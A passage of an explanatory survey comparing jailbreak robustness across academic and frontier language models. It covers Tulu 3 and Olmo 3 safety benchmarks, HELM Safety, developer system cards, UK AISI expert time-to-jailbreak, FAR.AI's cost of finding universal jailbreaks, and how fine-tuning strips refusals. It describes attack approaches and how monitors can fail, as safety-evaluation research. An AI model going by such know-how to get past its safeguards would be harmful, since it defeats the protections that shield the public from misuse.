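| XSTest | 87.1 | 93.6 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 92.4 |
| WildGuardTest | 81.3 | 93.1 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
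| JailbreakTrigger | 71.0 | 89.8 | 95.3 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 80.0 | 93.3 | 93.7 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 59.2 | 66.0 | 88.6 | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| Average | 76.5 | 87.0 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

In 2023, Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 was far harder to jailbreak than the academic models built on the same base. On these averages, Tulu 3 is harder to jailbreak than Meta's version, scoring about 10 points higher at 8B and 12 points higher at 70B. But the larger Tulu 3 did worse than Meta's model on Do-Anything-Now's hand-written templates, scoring 67.7% compared with 80.0%.

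Tulu 3 became less resistant to jailbreaks after its first stage of training. The 8B version failed to refuse 11.7% of the Do-Anything-Now prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 30.3% after DPO and 38.0% at the end of training. Its XSTest score rose over the same period, so some of the refusals that training removed may have been excessive. But that can't explain the Do-Anything-Now result, because every request in that test is harmful.

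The final stage had prompts for maths and for following precise instructions but none for safety, so it did not reward the model for refusing. A lack of safety prompts does not explain the larger drop during DPO, because that stage included tens of thousands of prompts from the same safety collections. The cause of that drop is unclear, but it shows that safety data early in training is not enough if later stages can weaken its effect.

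For closed models, Lambert and colleagues give only the average over the six tests.

| Model | Average safety score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) | 91.8 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 90.9 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 88.3 |
| Tulu 3 405B | 86.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 84.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 69.1 |

An academic 8B model scored 16 points higher than GPT-3.5 and about the same as GPT-4o mini. But the average also includes plain requests and harmless prompts, so it doesn't show how well each model handles jailbreaks. Tulu 3 70B averages 88.3% even though it failed on about a third of the hand-written templates. GPT-4o, which averages 90.9%, could have a similar weakness or could do consistently well.

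### Refusals and harmful answers are different measures

Subtracting Tulu 3's scores from 100 also doesn't give attack success rates, because the scores measure refusals. The final 8B model refused 94.7% of the HarmBench requests, but some of its answers to the other 5.3% may have been vague or off-topic, and HarmBench's own judge would have counted those as safe. The share of harmful answers is therefore probably at most about 5%, which is still much better than Tulu 2's 20.8%.

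The difference in metrics matters more for hand-written templates. The version of Tulu 2 trained on WildJailbreak had an attack success rate of 14.0%, which counts harmful answers, while Tulu 3 8B failed to refuse 38.0% of prompts. Because a model can fail to refuse without giving a harmful answer, these figures don't show that Tulu 3 is nearly three times as vulnerable.

JailbreakTrigger allows a closer comparison because both papers count refusals, although they use different judges. The original Tulu 2 refused 74.8% of these prompts, the version trained with WildJailbreak refused 86.8%, and the final Tulu 3 8B refused 85.5%. Tulu 3 was no more likely to refuse than an older model trained with enough safety data. This may be partly because WildJailbreak made up 40% of the older model's training examples but only about 5% of those in Tulu 3's first training stage.

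### How closely the tests resemble the training data

Before training Tulu 3, Lambert and colleagues searched public datasets for prompts that overlapped with their tests. The table gives the percentage of test prompts with a match in each dataset.

| Dataset | Test | Test prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (GPT-4 conversations) | Do-Anything-Now | 54.0 |
| WildChat (GPT-4 conversations) | JailbreakTrigger | 9.0 |
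| WildGuardMix | Do-Anything-Now | 39.7 |
| WildGuardMix | JailbreakTrigger | 19.0 |
| WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | 8.2 |
| WildJailbreak | HarmBench | 6.3 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Do-Anything-Now | 90.3 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | JailbreakTrigger | 75.0 |

The Tulu 3 team trained on cleaned versions of the first three datasets and left out LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million chatbot conversations. Memorised test prompts should therefore have had little effect on Tulu 3's scores.

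Cleaning the training data removes copies of test prompts, but some test attacks still resemble the data that remains. WildJailbreakTest was made with the same method as the WildJailbreak training data, and WildGuardTest is a companion to WildGuardMix. Tulu 3 70B is slightly ahead of Qwen 2.5 72B across all six tests, but on the other four it averages 86.2% to Qwen's 90.8%. On those four, Tulu 3 8B still leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 83.9% to 74.8%. Tulu 3's narrow lead over Qwen therefore depends on the two tests most similar to the training data, though its improvement over Meta's models does not.

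Even Do-Anything-Now and JailbreakTrigger are not fully independent of the WildJailbreak training data. Some of WildJailbreak's tactics came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains matches for 90.3% of the Do-Anything-Now prompts and 75.0% of the JailbreakTrigger prompts. A model could therefore learn the tactics from WildJailbreak's rewritten requests without seeing the test prompts. Training on known tactics is legitimate because attackers will keep using them, but it makes these results weak evidence of resistance to new tactics.

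Lambert and colleagues held back unseen tests for every other skill, such as maths and coding, but had none for safety. They could therefore have chosen data and settings that suited these six safety tests in particular. They also cannot rule out, as they note, that developers of closed models trained on the same tests, so the comparison could be biased in either direction.

All six tests use prompts written before anyone had seen Tulu 3's answers. A model can do well on such tests and still be vulnerable to attacks that adapt to its answers. R2D2, for example, resisted most hand-written templates but not TAP, which adapts to each answer. Tulu 3 was trained on far more varied safety data than R2D2 and may well do better against TAP or PAIR, but its published scores do not cover those attacks.

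### Olmo 3 and newer open recipes

AI2 also trains a family of models, Olmo, from scratch. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, released with the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage. Fine-tuning follows the same three steps as in Tulu 3.

AI2 built Olmo 3's base model as well, so Olmo 3 is not an academic chat model in the sense used for Vicuna. Training the 32B version that reasons before answering took about 56 days on up to 1,024 processors and cost an estimated $2.75 million. Olmo 3 is still relevant because outsiders can inspect its whole training recipe, unlike that of Llama or a frontier assistant. They can check whether a jailbreak test overlaps with the training data and test intermediate versions to find the stage at which a model stops refusing harmful requests.

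Olmo 3 (Ettinger and colleagues) puts less emphasis on safety than Tulu 3 (Lambert and colleagues), which listed safety among its core skills. Olmo 3's stated aims are reasoning over long texts, function calling, coding, following instructions, chat and factual knowledge, and its main table of results has no safety score. This is weak evidence about how the models behave, since a developer can include safety data without advertising it.

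*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) evaluates several open models on HarmBench, including Olmo and Apertus, a Swiss project that is also fully open. Its summary gives four percentages for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, ranging from 0.2% to 13.7%. These are not directly comparable with Vicuna's or Tulu 2's rates because the evaluation also covers languages other than English.

Several, but not all, of the models in that evaluation were markedly easier to jailbreak in languages other than English. *How I Aligned Your Model* attributes the differences between models more to safety training than to size, much as Mazeika and colleagues had concluded from the models of 2023. The safety tests for Tulu 2 and Tulu 3 were not designed to measure weaknesses in other languages, so a good score on them is little assurance that a model will refuse the same request outside English.

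## How do frontier assistants of 2025 and 2026 hold up?

Some recent frontier assistants are easy to jailbreak and others are very hard. The AI security research non-profit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading closed models and published the results in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). Hundreds of the attacks unlocked whole categories of dangerous requests on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none did so on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

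Those two models may still be breakable, because the attacks used on them did not adapt to their replies. Government experts who could adapt their attacks broke every system they had tested by late 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### Scores on direct requests

The models differ even when nobody tries to jailbreak them. HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard, combines HarmBench with four other tests covering social bias, blunt requests about severe harms, conversations with red-teamers, and over-refusal. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, collected the scores below on 3 November 2025. They run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The middle column is a plain average of the other four tests.

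| Model | HarmBench | Other four tests | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Nearly all the variation comes from HarmBench, where Grok-4 scores 58 points below GPT-5. The gap in their overall averages is only 14 points. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek R1 have open weights, but a closed model has the lowest score.

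These scores are for direct requests. According to Stanford's AIMS lab, which publishes a copy of the responses, HELM gives models each HarmBench behaviour as a plain request and uses its own judge, whereas HarmBench itself adds attacks. The AIMS copy comes from a newer release, 1.17.0, which covers 81 models and 400 requests. AIMS lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well.

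In *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, rate each response, and HELM averages their ratings and scales the result. The ratings include intermediate values, as Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* notes for one of the companion tests, so Gemini's 0.65 does not necessarily correspond to an attack success rate of 35%. A model would score 0.65 if it refused 65 of 100 requests and complied fully with the rest, or if it received perfect ratings on 30 responses and half marks on the other 70.

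If a model scores s, at most a share 1 − s of its responses received the worst rating, and at least a share 1 − s received less than the best. For Grok-4, this means at least 60% of responses fell short of the best rating, though some may have been only slightly unsafe.

Some of the 2025 scores are no better than those of much older models. In 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.63 on HELM's version of HarmBench, and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, scored 0.45. If HELM's scoring stayed the same, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as safe on direct requests as GPT-3.5, and Grok-4 was slightly worse than Mixtral. Tulu 3 8B, an academic model, refused about 95% of direct HarmBench requests in its developers' test. That probably puts it ahead of both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, even though the scoring was different.

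### Direct-request scores do not predict jailbreak resistance

Kaiyom and colleagues also tested nine models on HarmBench requests with GCG-Transfer text added. Scores fell by an average of 25.9%, and the order of the models changed:

| Model | Direct requests | With GCG-Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.77 |
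| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 0.63 | 0.28 |

Llama 3 8B was 17 points behind GPT-4 Turbo on direct requests but 3 points ahead under attack. A gap as wide as the one between GPT-5 and Grok-4 might well remain in a jailbreak test, but models with similar scores could easily change order.

Kaiyom and colleagues probably reused HarmBench's attack text, which was developed partly on Vicuna. If so, the table shows that attacks developed partly on an academic model still worked to some extent on OpenAI models released in the spring of 2024.

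HELM apparently stopped running this second test. The results files that Stanford CRFM (2024), the centre behind HELM, posted for an early release include a GCG-Transfer table, but the files for a May 2025 release do not. Jailbreak results for newer models therefore have to come from other sources, mostly the developers and a few independent testers.

### What the developers report

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, which accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes two jailbreak tests. Both measure the model's own resistance, because OpenAI ran them without the classifiers that protect the public product.

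The first test uses a fixed set of jailbreak prompts for biological, violent and cyber requests. Attacker models wrote the prompts after being instructed to get past earlier GPT models. The score is the share of prompts that the tested model refuses. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of Astra's training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise the attackers it trained against.

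In a separate announcement, *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage. If these prompts resemble those in the system card, they were selected because they beat older models, so those models would do badly on them by design. Astra could refuse fewer requests than Sol in a test built from attacks developed against Astra.

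The second test in the system card partly addresses this problem. Its attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and a response counts against the model if it could meaningfully help someone carry out the harmful request. OpenAI reports the result for different numbers of attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. Small improvements in the single-attempt rate matter a great deal against a persistent attacker. If the attempts are independent, a model that withstands 99% of single attempts withstands 100 in a row only about 37% of the time, compared with about 90% for a model that withstands 99.9%.

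OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, and that the attackers were quite different from those used in its training. This result is better evidence of general robustness than the result on the fixed set, although OpenAI designed the attackers, ran the test and scored it.

Despite the earlier improvement, a company's newer model can evidently be easier to jailbreak in some respects than the one it replaces. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's card for two November models. OpenAI had observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and responded by changing which high-risk requests both models refuse. Mowshowitz describes the problem as only partly mitigated.

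System cards from different companies are also hard to compare. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 relied on attack success rates from 200-attempt campaigns, in which the attacker learns from earlier attempts, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reported resistance to attempted jailbreaks. Even a robust model can have a high attack success rate over 200 attempts.

Prompt injection is also easily confused with jailbreaking. It means hiding instructions in a web page or document to redirect an AI system that reads it, so the user is often the victim rather than the attacker. For one such test, the Astra card reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are weak evidence of whether a user could persuade either model to answer a harmful request.

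### How long an expert needs

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many harmful requests to the same system. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, described such an attack as more like a recipe for getting accurate, harmful information over the many exchanges a dangerous project would require than a way to make a model say something toxic once.

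By this standard, the institute had broken every system it had tested. In its report, which covers models released up to October 2025, it found that successful attacks produced forbidden information about as accurate as a similar model would give without safeguards. This is a more serious failure than most successful attacks in HarmBench, which counts an attack as successful if the model makes even a flawed attempt at a single request.

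The effort required nonetheless rose sharply between two leading systems released six months apart. The institute tested both with requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a public jailbreak to the earlier system. For the later one, experts had to invent a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

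This comparison covers only two unnamed systems, and the institute does not say that they came from the same developer. It shows that much stronger protection was possible by 2025, but not that the typical assistant had become 40 times harder to break. Other results in the report suggest that it had not, since some very recent systems could still be broken with simple, widely available jailbreaks.

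Protection also varied within a single system. According to a summary of Davies's talk, jailbreaking it took about five hours of expert work for biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute suggests this is because developers build some classifiers specifically for biological misuse, and because they can block more without inconveniencing ordinary users in areas where few people have a legitimate need for the information. Even in a well-protected area, some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

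More capable models were not reliably safer. Using data from a public attack competition, the institute found that models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes robustness mainly to how much effort a developer puts into safeguards. Mazeika and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about training and model size in 2024.

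### Why time and cost can separate systems that ASR cannot

Developers can train their models against published jailbreaks, so a model can have an ASR near zero on old attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. Even with new attacks, a short test cannot distinguish between small success rates. Suppose one new attack in 1,000 works on system A and one in 50,000 works on system B. In a test of 200 attacks, none will succeed against A about 82% of the time, and none will succeed against B more than 99% of the time, so both will probably appear to have an ASR of zero. An attacker who keeps trying will need, on average, 1,000 attempts to succeed against A and 50,000 against B.

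Time to a first success is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on the expert's skill, prior knowledge and luck, and describes only the first person to find the jailbreak. Once somebody publishes a method that took seven hours to develop, the next attacker may be able to use it in minutes, until the developer blocks it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a system for rating jailbreaks that treats difficulty as one factor among several. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four measures, each scored from zero to three: how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of misuse it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Capability counts most, because a jailbreak matters little if it adds nothing to what other tools already provide. The draft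 covers cyber misuse, and the Forum advises against relying on it yet.

### The price of a jailbreak in 2026

FAR.AI measured the money needed for a jailbreak instead of the hours. It collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques, then combined them randomly into 1,000 attacks and with an expert's guidance into 500 more. It tested these attacks across five risk areas, including chemical, biological and cyber threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area.

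| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | With expert guidance | Cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The cost on Claude and GPT, the two strongest models, was at least 245 times the cost on Grok and 51 times the cost on Gemini. These ratios are minimums because the search on those two models ended without a success. The dollar figures appear to cover only fees for using the models, not the expert's time. The expert's guidance clearly mattered. With half as many attempts, guided search produced six times as many universal jailbreaks as random search on Grok and almost 13 times as many on Gemini.

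Zero in 1,500 is an impressive result, but if the attacks were independent random samples, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 500. An attack that worked on half of the requests would not have counted as universal, so either model may still have given some harmful answers.

FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says the test was deliberately not the hardest possible, since it did not use attacks that adapt after each refusal. This explains how FAR.AI could find nothing on two models when the UK institute's experts had always found something. The two groups also tested different models, so the 2026 systems might have held out longer against the institute too.

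Some independent evidence suggests that persistent attackers are more likely to succeed. Gray Swan (2026), a company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers including Zico Kolter, launched a public tracker of AI hazards in December. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker shows that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also does private evaluations for AI developers.

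### What surrounds the model

Frontier assistants usually combine a trained model with other safeguards. OpenAI describes three layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen for misuse during use, and later analysis to detect and disrupt abusers. The model also behaves more cautiously with accounts that appear risky. In a risk report, Anthropic lists similar measures for models under its stricter protections, along with restricted access, payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks, and a process for responding quickly to new jailbreaks.

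Each layer gives the developer another chance to stop an attack. A jailbreak that gets the model to answer may still fail because a classifier flags the answer as harmful. If it gets past both, the developer may find it through later monitoring and can then close the account or update the classifier for everyone. An attacker who needs many attempts also risks detection on each one, which a laboratory test with unlimited attempts does not measure.

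Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that these outer layers can contribute a lot. The model refused only 59% of the requests in OpenAI's test of cyber jailbreaks, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, in cyber or any other area. OpenAI had strengthened the classifiers around GPT-5.6, adding some that read the model's internal activity, and these may have stopped attacks that the model itself would not have refused. But the difference could also come from the attacks, since OpenAI's attackers were trying specifically to beat GPT models, while FAR.AI recombined public techniques.

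The same network can have different levels of protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model released in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. A jailbreak rate for "the model" would be ambiguous unless the testers specified which form they tested.

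Outer layers can fail too. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a monitoring model weaker than the assistant may not understand everything the assistant does. Making the assistant more capable can then make the system easier to attack, unless the developer also improves the monitor.

People who download Vicuna or Tulu get only the weights. They can add a classifier, and the JailbreakBench results showed that even a simple filter would remove much of Vicuna's disadvantage. But the owner of a copy can switch off a filter that runs on their own computer, so it only protects against other people who use that copy. The owner can also alter the weights. According to the institute, basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals trained into an open model. The developer also can't fix a jailbreak in copies that people have already downloaded.

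An academic model's attack success rate matters very little when its owner is malicious, because the owner can remove the model's refusals instead of jailbreaking it. It matters more when someone else runs the model as a service and the attacker can only send it inputs. Davies said in a talk that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. According to the institute's report, experts broke open models about as quickly as they broke the less well-defended closed systems.

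Closed weights do not always prevent such changes either, because some developers let customers fine-tune their models through an API. In February 2025, FAR.AI reported on its *Red-Teaming & Evaluation* page that fine-tuning removed the guardrails of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku as easily as those of the open-weight DeepSeek R1.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data might protect open models more lastingly because, if it works, it would still limit what a model can do after its owner has removed every refusal. The institute cites early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning some harmful skills while preserving harmless ones, but says it is unclear how precisely or how well the technique works in practice.
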